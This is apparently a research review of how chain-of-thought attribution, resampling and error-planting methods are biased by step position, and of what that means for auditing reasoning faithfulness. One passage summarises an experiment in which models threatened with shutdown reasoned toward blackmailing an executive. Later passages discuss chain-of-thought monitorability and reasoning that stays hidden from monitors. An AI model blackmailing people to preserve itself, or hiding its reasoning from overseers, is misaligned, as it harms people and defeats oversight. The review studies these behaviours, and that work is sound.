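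The hint test in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* shows the weakest position effect. The researchers used false hints, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and only questions the model had answered correctly. They counted a success only when the model switched to the suggested option. The test covered four models, not just R1-Llama-8B.

| Model | Hint at the start | Hint at the end |
|---|---|---|
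| R1-Llama-8B | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 69.8% |
| Phi4-mini | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 25.3% |

All four models followed the hint 1 to 6 points more often at the end. The paper gives no error bars, so the smaller differences could be noise. Even for the first two models, the odds of following the hint rose by only about a third.

When the hint comes first, the model's original reasoning follows it and normally leads to a different answer. R1-Llama-8B still switched to the hinted option 60% of the time. With a strong bias toward the latest conclusion, it would have kept its original answer. Unlike an ordinary step, the hint is presented as an expert's opinion, which may keep it influential at any distance. If so, a plain statement of the answer could be more sensitive to position. Model type may matter too, because these models were trained to write long reasoning,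 while Garcia's header test used an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

Mathematical content may explain another part of the gap. In the same paper, hints had less effect in maths and logic than in other subjects, and less effect in larger models. With an arithmetic chain, the model can check a stated answer against the steps. Running the hint test and Garcia's header test on the same problems with the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the wording, but nobody has done this.

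The best explanation for small models on arithmetic is that the model picks out text that resembles an answer and gives the most weight to the latest candidate. Position matters, since the same answer usually has more influence at the end. But position can't fully explain the results, because the last third no longer matters much when it contains no answer, and because wording changes how often models copy a final number. Both effects appear weaker for larger models and other subjects, but the evidence is thin.

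A cleaner corruption test would leave no answer in the chain to copy. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to cut each chain off where it begins to comment on the final answer. GPT-5 then made small edits, such as negations and word swaps, so that the chain implied the opposite answer without stating it. A model that changes its answer after reading such a chain must have drawn the conclusion itself. Preparing chains this way would also help attribution studies.

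Ferrao and colleagues found steep attribution slopes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Ming Liu tested the same model on similar problems and saw it copy a wrong final number 92% of the time, so its late-heavy profile probably reflects fairly accurately what the finished text contributes to the answer. The last step's high score could come almost entirely from the number written there, whether or not the model needed the earlier steps to work out that number.

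## Resampling and early-error tests

Copying explains how a model gets its answer from a finished chain, but not how it reached that answer while writing the chain. To study this, researchers stop the model partway, change a step and let it write the rest again. Early steps can decide the answer in these tests, but the evidence that they matter more than late steps is mixed.

### How Thought Anchors scores a sentence

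Bogdan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to write long reasoning before answering. They chose ten competition problems from the MATH dataset that it solved 25–75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. To score a sentence, they:

1. kept everything before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, so that each run began with a replacement sentence and ended with an answer
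2. kept the sentence as well and let the model continue another 100 times
3. used a second, small model to compare the meaning of each replacement with the original, and discarded those that were too similar
4. measured how far the answers in the remaining runs differed from those in the runs that kept the sentence.

The runs in the second step can also serve as the first step for the next sentence, so a chain of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 runs.

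The similarity score in the third step is the cosine between two vectors that represent meaning. The cutoff was 0.8, the median for all pairs of originals and replacements, so about half of the replacements passed. The difference in the fourth step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

score = Σ p′(a) × log(p′(a) / p(a)), summed over all answers a

Here p(a) is the share of runs that give answer a when the sentence stays, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of runs with the original sentence and 40% with the replacement, and answers 20 in the rest. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.75.

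The score would also be 0.75 if 19 and 20 traded places, so it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score.

They also point out that the filter sometimes leaves very few runs. If only 10 of 100 replacements differ enough from the original, a share of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points instead of 5. Since KL divergence can't be negative, this noise tends to raise scores. The problem should mostly affect calculations, because the model usually replaces a calculation with a similar one.

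### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had a language model sort the sentences into eight types. Among the common types, planning sentences scored highest, along with expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"). Calculations and recalled facts scored lower. The noise can't explain this ranking, since it would have favoured calculations. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results.

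The ranking changed when the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, with calculations shifting the answer most. A plan has little effect on an immediate answer, but it can determine which calculations the model writes later.

Sentences that set up the problem came about 10% of the way through the chain on average and had moderately high scores. Self-checks came mostly in the second half and scored lower. Sentences that stated the final answer came about 90% of the way through and had the lowest scores, although there were only about 20 of them. These averages compare types of sentence, so they don't show that the same sentence would score higher if it came earlier. They also leave out the end of each chain, after the point where more than 98% of runs gave the same answer. Sentences there would score close to zero, so including them would lower the late part of the profile further.

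One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading digit needs only three bits. Sentence 13 then introduced the idea of converting the number to decimal first, and the chain went on to reach the correct answer, 19. This sentence had the highest score in the chain, although it contains no calculation or answer. It came well before the point where all the model's runs agreed, which took about 74 sentences. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the sentence's importance.

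Late sentences can matter too. In a problem about page numbers, the model decided in sentence 83 to recheck a count. That decision raised the probability of sentence 90, which states its final answer, by 41 percentage points.

### Attention and masking on the same chains

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from later sentences, excluding the closest ones, and selected the heads with the most uneven distribution. These "receiver heads" attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks.

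Heads with uneven attention seem to contribute to the model's performance. Disabling 512 of its 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28% when the researchers chose those with the most uneven attention, and to 37% when they mostly chose other heads from the same layers.

Position affects these attention scores in two opposite ways. Each token's attention adds up to 1, so as the chain grows, more sentences compete for it. This lowers the scores of late sentences, which receive attention only when there are already many competitors. But late sentences are closer to the text that follows them, which raises their scores. In a chain of 120 sentences, sentence 100 is never more than about 20 sentences from a later one, while sentence 20 can be 100 away. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, and ignoring the nearest neighbours only partly corrects for the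 second.

The receiver-head scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the resampling scores and 0.19 with the masking scores. The correlation between masking and resampling was similarly low, at 0.20. An auditor who switched methods would therefore get a very different ranking of the same sentences. Self-checks, for example, received a lot of attention but had little influence on the answer under resampling.

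### When a removed idea comes back

A model can restate an idea after researchers remove it. If they remove a plan from sentence 5 but the model restates it in sentence 9, the answer may stay the same and the plan will seem unimportant. This problem is more likely for early sentences because more text follows them.

When a sentence is removed, its idea can reappear later in the chain. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience, and they compute the sentence's score from only the runs in which nothing similar appears later.

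Their main test put four models in a fictional company that planned to shut them down and whose emails contained evidence of an executive's affair. They took 20 chains per model that ended in blackmail. Ordinary resampling gave all types of sentence similar scores. With the stricter method, plans stood out, while statements about self-preservation scored only 0.001–0.003 and were the easiest to remove.

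The stricter method has a selection problem because it chooses runs by what happens after the change. Runs that end in blackmail usually contain a plan for it, so discarding every run in which the plan returns also discards many that end in blackmail. This could make the plan look more influential than it was. The objection applies less to the low scores for self-preservation.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of changing a chain. Sentences that the model itself produced at the same point affected the rate of blackmail much more than sentences written by hand or taken from other chains, which had little effect. Tests that insert foreign text may therefore underestimate the influence of a step. In maths problems, however, the model's own replacements had no visible effect on the next lines of text 32% of the time, compared with 9% for handwritten ones.

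Another experiment traced how a hint affects a chain that never mentions it. The researchers told DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which this worked. For each, they took one chain that reached the hinted answer, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some increase was inevitable because every chain ended in that answer, but it was usually gradual rather than sudden, so no single sentence was decisive, whether early or late.

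### Does the first step decide the answer?

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* argues that the first step has the most influence. It sampled 64 chains for each of 60 problems from AIME, a maths competition, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and counted a new step wherever the model wrote "Alternatively".

They first compared the meaning of each step with that of the final conclusion. Similarity was highest for the first step and declined from there. This is weak evidence about influence, because a first step and a conclusion may resemble each other just by describing the same problem. As the paper acknowledges, the word "Alternatively" can also come late or not at all, so a first step may contain a whole attempt at a solution. Later steps may be shorter checks or different approaches, which would resemble the conclusion less.

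The researchers then made the model answer after only the first step. When this early answer was wrong, the final answer was right about 40% less often. The correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60. The researchers had already excluded questions that the model always or never solved.

Differences in question difficulty could produce this pattern even if the first step had no influence on the final answer. Suppose that the early and final answers are each right 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one, and that they are independent within each question. If we pool equal numbers of chains from the two questions, the final answer is right in 82% of cases after a right early answer and 18% after a wrong one. The correlation is 0.64, slightly higher than the one in the study.

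The researchers also grouped questions by difficulty, which limits this problem. In the hardest group, the model's accuracy on each question was at most 33%. If the first step didn't affect accuracy on any of those questions, accuracy after a right first step and after a wrong one would both be between 0 and 33%, so they could differ by at most 33 points. The reported difference was 43%. If this means percentage points, as seems likely, difficulty can't account for all of it.

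Even so, without the same figures for later steps, the correlation can't show that the first step has the most influence. An early answer based on the first two steps should predict the final answer just as well, and probably better, since the model has done more of its reasoning by then.

In the third test, the researchers took the model's correct final conclusion and removed the sentences that stated the answer outright. They put what remained at the start of a new chain, followed by "Alternatively", and let the model continue. To make a wrong version, they changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared.

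| Model | Accuracy, right version | Accuracy, wrong version | Tokens written after the wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 8,087 |

These are large drops, but the altered text is a complete solution ending in a wrong number rather than an ordinary first step, much like the planted answers in Garcia and Ming Liu's experiments. The first model wrote little before answering, so it may simply have accepted the planted number. Qwen3-8B wrote about seven times as much and still lost 34 points, which suggests that a wrong result can persist through a lot of further reasoning. But neither model read the same text in the middle or at the end of a chain, so the test can't separate a preference for early text from a tendency to follow stated answers.

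The paper's own benchmark suggests a smaller effect. When given a question with a faulty first step, eight open-weight reasoning models each lost at most 11.4% in accuracy.

Du and colleagues tested more directly whether models settle on wrong answers early. They had Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters continue their own chains 50 times from every paragraph, mostly without the long "thinking" mode. The models favoured the final answer from the first paragraph onwards in only 1–3% of chains that ended in a wrong answer. For the smallest model in thinking mode, the figure was 12.4%. These paragraphs are much shorter than steps that run until "Alternatively", so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. A model may commit to a mistake during its first attempt but after the first paragraph.

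Scalena and colleagues provide further evidence against early commitment. On competition maths problems, many of gpt-oss-20b's chains reached one or more confident but temporary answers before the final one.

### Errors at different points in the chain

To isolate the effect of position, researchers need to plant similar errors at several depths. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, making changes 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through a model's own chain. They tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems in maths, science and logic. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. They deleted everything after the change and let the model continue from there eight times.

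In most conditions, the models gave the right answer in at least five of the eight runs on nearly every problem. Earlier changes did more damage, and larger models recovered better. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the chain.

von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, so recovery is probably harder on problems near the limit of a model's ability. A chain cut at 90% may also already contain the answer in its intact part, while one cut at 10% leaves most of the work to do again. Some of the extra failures after early changes could therefore happen without any error. Subtracting the failure rate of undisturbed runs from the same point would remove them.

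Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found the opposite pattern. They planted wrong numbers and symbols at different points in correct chains and had the model resume from the error. Errors in later steps were more likely to lead to a wrong final answer. They call this "late-stage fragility" and suggest that the model often corrects early errors but no longer checks its final calculations. They tested this on two sets of maths problems, one at grade-school level with solutions of two to eight steps.

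The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on what the error replaces and how much reasoning follows it. In a short grade-school solution, the last step usually contains the answer, and the model has little left to write except to repeat it. In a long chain from a reasoning model, a wrong step 90% of the way through follows thousands of words of intact reasoning, and the model still has room to notice the mistake. The fragility that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore come as much from the model copying the answer as from any general weakness late in a chain.

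### Attention when a model reconsiders

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the moment when a reasoning model starts to reconsider an answer it has already reached. They argue that the model forms a quick guess from the question alone, and that a conflict between this guess and the reasoning causes unnecessary checking.

The researchers measured attention on letter-counting problems, such as how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". Average attention per token falls as the text gets longer, so they divided each weight by the weight a token would get if attention were split equally among all tokens so far. A weight of 0.003 at position 1,000 becomes 3. They ignored the first three tokens to avoid attention sinks. When the model was about to write a word such as "Wait", its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level. In the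 strawberry example, attention also shifted to the model's early restatement of the question and away from the count that had produced the right answer.

Dang and colleagues tested whether the question had a causal effect by deleting it as soon as the model had reached a first answer. Across five datasets, this shortened the remaining reasoning by 31–53%, while accuracy fell by less than one point on the simple tasks and rose on the harder ones. Part of the change could come from the unusual input, since the model had to continue without the question.

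This supports a continuing influence of the prompt more than of the first reasoning steps. But scores on the finished text leave out indirect effects, such as when an early sentence matters because it led the model to write "Wait" halfway through.

### The positional tilt of resampling

Position also affects resampling. A change early in a chain can alter the reasoning that follows because the model still has many possible continuations, whereas near the end the text often leaves only one plausible answer.

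A simple formula makes this precise. Let p be the probability that the model will answer correctly, measured again after every step. It starts at some value p₀ and ends at 1 or 0. Each value already averages over everything the model might write next, so the next change is zero on average. In any sequence with this property, the squared changes have a fixed expected total:

expected sum of squared changes = p₀ × (1 − p₀)

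If p₀ is 0.5, the total is 0.25. A first step that moves p to either 0.9 or 0.1 uses 0.16 of it, leaving only 0.09 for all the later steps. Resampling can't assign those steps much credit, even if they do essential calculations, because the outcome is no longer very uncertain. This doesn't always favour early steps, because the outcome can remain uncertain until the last line of the chain.

The total also depends on the problem. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems with success rates of 25–75%, which have totals between 0.19 and 0.25, close to the maximum. If a model solves the problem about Roger's tennis balls 99% of the time, the total is 0.01, so even a necessary step will score close to zero.

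In Du and colleagues' data, only about 2% of the smallest model's steps clearly changed the probability of its eventual answer by at least 10 percentage points. Easier datasets had fewer chains with any such step.

Self-correction has the opposite effect, because an early error has more chances to be repaired. If every planted error is equally serious and each later step has a 10% chance of fixing it, an error in step 1 of a ten-step chain survives 39% of the time, one in step 9 survives 90% of the time, and one in step 10 always survives. The effects would rise steadily towards the end even if the model gave no extra weight to recent text. The profile from a resampling or early-error test therefore depends on whether the greater freedom after an early step outweighs the greater chance of repair.

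### Do early effects contradict late-heavy scores?

Attribution scores on a finished chain mostly don't match resampling results, because the scores usually measure direct effects and resampling measures total effects. A plan can have a large total effect but almost no direct effect, and an answer line can have the reverse.

Macar and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B deciding whether to interview job applicants. The model almost always answered no after writing "Therefore, the answer is no", but that sentence had very little causal effect under resampling because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. A method that deletes the sentence from the finished text could still give it a high score.

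Resampling doesn't always give final-answer sentences low scores. Du and colleagues found that final-answer sentences were the most likely to change the outcome in Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers, which suggests that the model sometimes came up with its answer only at the end. In that case, a high score for the last step would be accurate by either measure.

Results for early steps can't show whether late-heavy scores are inflated. A test that keeps the written steps is more informative, and *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* comes close to one. It removes sentences that give away the answer, cuts each chain where it is already sufficient, and deletes as many remaining steps as possible without losing the correct answer. On average, 18–31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and dataset.

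They then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations which steps were necessary. Its predictions correlated little with a step's position in the chain. This evidence is indirect because the correlation involves the classifier's predictions and because the researchers chose which steps to delete partly from gradient scores. But if the need for a step rose steeply with position even without stated answers, the predictions should have correlated more strongly with position.

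## Consequences for checking whether reasoning is faithful

An attribution profile weighted toward late positions can lead an auditor to reject a sound chain of thought or accept a bad one. It can also make two models look different when only the lengths of their chains differ.

### Early steps that look decorative

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative when altering it barely changes the model's answer. On a maths benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote met their threshold. Across the eight models compared, most decorative steps were intermediate calculations. They conclude that such chains can't be fully trusted as a record of how the models reached their answers.

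But intermediate calculations are the kind of step most likely to affect the answer through later steps, and the score leaves out that effect. When the chain is cut off after "2 cans of 3 balls make 6", that step gets credit only if the model can do the remaining addition without writing it down. An auditor who relied on such immediate answers would also have dismissed the conversion to decimal in the problem about binary digits, even though that idea put the chain on the right track.

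Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss some causal pathways, but they also have evidence that many low-scoring steps are dispensable. They removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 chains and trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on what remained. Its accuracy stayed at 88%, while its average chain shrank from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is about 33%. A model that can learn to leave out such steps without losing accuracy probably didn't need many of them. However, the training changed the model, and a shorter average chain doesn't show which of the original steps had no effect. To call a particular step decorative, an auditor also needs evidence about its total effect.

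### High scores for copied text

A high score on the last step also doesn't prove that the model followed its reasoning. When Garcia combined wrong reasoning with a correct answer line, Qwen2.5-3B still gave the right answer 95% of the time. An auditor who saw a high score for the answer line in those chains could wrongly conclude that the model had followed the steps above it, even though they didn't lead to that answer.

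The same could happen in a chain that the model writes itself. Suppose a model picks an option because of a hint in the prompt, writes an unrelated justification and ends with "The answer is B". The last line may well score highest in the finished chain, but that score would not show that the hint led to the answer. To find out whether the steps produced the answer, the auditor has to change an earlier step and let the model write the rest again.

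### Chains of different lengths

Chain length can change a profile even when models use their steps in the same way. Take again a chain in which a step's influence halves with each step of distance, starting from 1 for the last step. If we fit a line to the scores in the same way as Ferrao and colleagues, the slope depends on the number of steps:

| Steps in the chain | Slope |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 |
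| 6 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.69 |
| 24 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.22 |

The slope for 6 steps is about four times the slope for 50, although both chains follow the same rule.

Differences in chain length especially affect that study's comparison between languages, because the Bengali chains had the steepest slopes but averaged barely more than one step. The comparison between its two models is less affected. Under the halving rule, lengthening the chains from 3.5 steps to 6 would make the slope slightly steeper, so the flatter slope of the model with longer chains needs another explanation.

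Counting how often the last step scores highest has a similar problem. If scores were random, the last step would score highest in a third of three-step chains but only a tenth of ten-step chains. Naagarajan and Streif, in their work on agent failures, allow for this by also reporting how often a random guess would be right, which is the average of 1/n across runs, where n is the number of steps in each run.

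### Garcia's protocol

Garcia proposes three requirements for corruption tests. They are also useful before interpreting attribution scores:

1. Compare the model's accuracy with the chain to its accuracy from the question alone. The difference should be statistically significant in a paired test.
2. Record where the chains state the final answer, and flag the position as a possible confound if it is always the same.
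3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results whether or not they are significant.

When chains end with an answer line, Garcia also recommends replacing that line with a neutral sentence and repeating the third step. If the most sensitive position changes, the original result reflected where the answer was written.

Roger's problem would probably fail the first requirement, since most current models can work out the answer, 11, without a chain. Small samples can make this control inconclusive. On Garcia's 60 synthetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 18% with the chain and 8% without it, a difference that chance could explain. With very large samples, a gap of two percentage points can be statistically significant even if the chain made no difference to almost all of the answers, so the size of the gap is more informative than the significance test. Auditors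 can also restrict the analysis to problems that the model can't solve without a chain.

Problem difficulty matters for the same reason. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a chain, removed the steps after it and had Gemma-2-9B continue. Numerical errors led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Someone auditing this model on the easier problems would find that almost no step mattered, early or late.

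Garcia's protocol mainly protects against mistaking a copied answer for computation. Because it keeps the rest of the chain as written, it can still miss early steps that act through later ones. Thirds are also coarse, since each would cover about 48 sentences in the chains of about 144 sentences that Bogdan and colleagues studied. Garcia considers the protocol most important for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, because both the copying and the effect of the answer line had almost disappeared in the one 32-billion-parameter model tested.

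### Further checks and their costs

Removing the answer line and scoring the chain again roughly doubles the computation. The remaining steps often still contain the answer, as "5 + 6 = 11" does, so a stricter version also removes the result of the last calculation. The replacement text can also affect accuracy. The neutral sentence that lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy raised Phi-3-mini's from 34% to 90%. When accuracy changes this much, the scores for the original and edited chains may reflect quite different behaviour.

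Comparing scores at equal distance requires no extra computation if the method already scores every step against every later one, as the method of Wei and colleagues does. An auditor could compare the influence of step 2 on step 4 with that of step 18 on step 20. If such pairs have similar scores on average, late steps score highly for the answer only because they are close to it.

Distance can be measured in steps or as a fraction of the chain. A gap of two steps is half the length of a five-step chain but only about a tenth of a 20-step chain. Wei and colleagues calculate both measures, and an auditor comparing models should look at both. Neither measure shows whether nearby text matters because of recency bias or because each step builds on the one before.

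Reordering independent steps can help separate those two causes. Suppose Roger buys 2 cans of 3 tennis balls and 4 packs of 2 golf balls. The model can work out the 6 and the 8 in either order before adding them. If the second calculation scores higher in both orders, position explains the difference. Each new order has to be scored again, and many chains have few steps that can move. The final calculation usually can't move, so this check doesn't cover the step that auditors most want to know about.

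Auditors can also write chains with known dependencies. For example, step 2 of a ten-step chain could state a random number, steps 3 to 9 could discuss something else, and step 10 could say to double the number. An accurate method should give high scores to steps 2 and 10 only. Auditors can then move the number to step 5 or step 8 to see how the scores change with position while the true dependency stays the same. A few dozen such chains are easy to write and score. But they don't look much like the chains that models write, so a method that does well on them may still fail on real reasoning.

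The auditor should also confirm that changing the number changes the answer as expected, because a label based on convention can have a positional bias. Naagarajan and Streif found that replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in nearly 40% of failures on airline tasks but only about 2% on retail tasks; the other labels were based on convention.

The most informative check is to run leave-one-out and resampling on the same chain, because the combination of direct and total effects narrows down the explanation:

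| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | the step matters, and no later step replaces it |
| low | high | the step acts through later steps |
| high | low | the model copies from the step, or would have written a similar one anyway |
| low | low | the step is decorative, another step repeats it, or the model can work out its content again |

Resampling takes much more compute than leave-one-out. For a chain of 20 steps with 25 tokens each, leave-one-out takes 20 passes over about 500 tokens, or 10,000 tokens. Resampling 100 times from the start of every step takes 2,000 runs that average about 260 new tokens, or more than 500,000 tokens. Models also generate tokens one at a time, which is slower than processing existing text. To use less compute, an auditor could resample only the steps whose classification would change the verdict, such as early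 steps with low direct effects.

Wei and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for the direct measurement by blocking attention to a step in a single layer and recomputing only a small part of the model. On grade-school maths, the resulting rankings scored at most about half as well as those from full deletion.

### Subtracting a positional baseline

If a position-only baseline is available, an auditor can subtract it from the scores. The numbers in this example are invented:

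| Step | Score | Position-only baseline | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The last step's adjusted score is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, which means it scored 0.15 more than an average sentence in the same position. The first two steps have negative adjusted scores because they scored below average for their positions. This does not mean that they made the answer less likely.

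The baseline is an estimate. If it ranges from 0.35 to 0.55 depending on the replacement sentences, the adjusted score ranges from 0.05 to 0.25.

The argument for subtracting the position effect is that a score of 0.60 is hard to interpret when any sentence in last place would get about 0.45. Subtracting it also makes steps in different positions easier to compare. If the 0.45 comes from a flaw in the attribution method, subtracting it is clearly right.

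However, the 0.45 baseline may reflect a real effect. If the model has a recency bias, its answer depends on whatever text comes last, and deleting the last step would have the full effect indicated by the 0.60 score. The adjusted score would then understate how much the model relied on that step. The model may also have learned to rely on late text because the last step usually contains the result, in which case part of the baseline reflects a sensible way of reading chains.

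This kind of subtraction has a precedent in research on long prompts. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, treated the attention that a document receives as the sum of two parts:

attention to document at position k = relevance of document + positional bias at k + noise

To estimate the positional part, they put the same dummy document in each position and measured the attention it received. They then subtracted this from the attention to the real document in that position. To test the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, they put the document containing the answer in the middle of 20 documents. That document ranked in the top three for attention 21% of the time before the subtraction and 68% of the time after it. Adjusting the attention inside the model in a similar way improved its answers by 6 to 15 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle.

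They also tested whether the two parts simply add up. If they do, the difference in attention between two documents should be the same at every position. The differences at two positions had a rank correlation of 0.76, so additivity was a reasonable approximation for documents. It may be less accurate for reasoning steps, whose meaning depends on what comes before them.

The precedent supports subtracting the positional part of attention to find relevant text, but an auditor wants to know which text the model used. When Hsieh and colleagues examined wrong answers, they found that in 74% of cases the document most similar to the model's response was in the half that received more attention. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the positional part of the attention influenced what the model wrote. Subtracting it would hide a likely cause of those errors. The documents were also in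 arbitrary order, so their position carried no information about relevance. The order of steps in a chain of thought, however, usually reflects its logic. Hsieh and colleagues warn that positional bias may be useful for some tasks.

A correction for position also can't identify which early step deserves the credit. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a simple rule for locating errors in agent runs that penalizes steps more the later they come. This shifts blame towards earlier steps regardless of which ones the later steps depend on. If Roger's chain began with a remark about the weather, the same correction would raise the rank of both the remark and the multiplication.

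Auditors should therefore report both numbers. The 0.60 estimates how much the answer depended on having that step in that place, and the 0.15 estimates how much of that dependence was specific to the step.

### Graders that mark late steps down

Position can also bias audits that rely on reading the chain, but in the opposite direction. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether steps in maths solutions were sound, and compared its judgements with those of human experts. In the first fifth of the solutions, it accepted slightly more steps than the experts. In the last fifth, it accepted 59.9% of steps, compared with 92.1% for the experts. The gap was largest for restatements in the last fifth, where GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate was 43.9 percentage points below the experts', and it was 34.4 points for late calculations.

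Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that the model rates steps more strictly as the text gets longer and confuses a step's soundness with its closeness to the final answer. They also note that later steps tend to be longer and more complex. GPT-5-mini underrated steps longer than 200 characters by about 30 points, so step length may explain part of the trend.

The correction gives the grader information about its past errors and has it grade the steps again. This reduced the overall gap from 7.8 points to 0.9. But on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The grader became more lenient without getting much better at finding errors, and it still underrated late steps.

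Combining these judgements with attribution scores could be misleading, because the judgements are about whether a step is sound, while the scores are about whether it influenced the answer. A closing line that correctly restates the answer may get the highest attribution score but a poor grade. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the model relied most on its worst reasoning.

Graders are also unreliable when asked how a model used a step. Jia and Mu had a language model classify 15,336 cases in which Gemma recovered from a planted error. The share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of the instructions. By contrast, two human annotators agreed on 97% of a separate sample of 500 classifications. The wording didn't affect whether the final answer was right or wrong, so an audit is more reliable when it counts changed answers.

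### Attribution in current audits

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods the company tried in its alignment assessment. An attribution graph traces how features inside the model contribute to an output. Unlike scores for written steps, a graph can include computation that never appears in the text.

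Anthropic's later *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) includes tests of chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Separate analyses examine internal activations for things the model doesn't put into words, such as awareness that it is being evaluated. The card describes Mythos 5's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. If this trend continues, reading the reasoning alone will become less reliable, and tests that change the text and measure the effect will become more useful.

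*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that never appears in the text. Step-by-step attribution has the same limitation. If a method rescales its scores to add up to 1, the written steps share all the credit even when the deciding factor was never written down.

Outsiders face a further obstacle when a company hides the chain or shows only a summary. Each method needs a different kind of access:

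- leave-one-out needs the full chain and the probabilities the model assigns to its text
- resampling needs a way to make the model continue from a chosen point in the chain
- gradient and attention methods need access to the model's internals.

A summary can't replace the chain in any of these tests. It may merge steps, change their order or leave out an answer line, any of which would change a positional profile. Even accurate scores for a summary's sentences would describe a text the model didn't use to produce its answer.

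Outsiders who can't see the chain of thought can still change the question or add hints to the prompt, and count how often the answer changes. These tests can show that something in the prompt influenced the model, but they can't show whether the influence came through an early or a late step, or whether the model copied its answer from the end of its reasoning.
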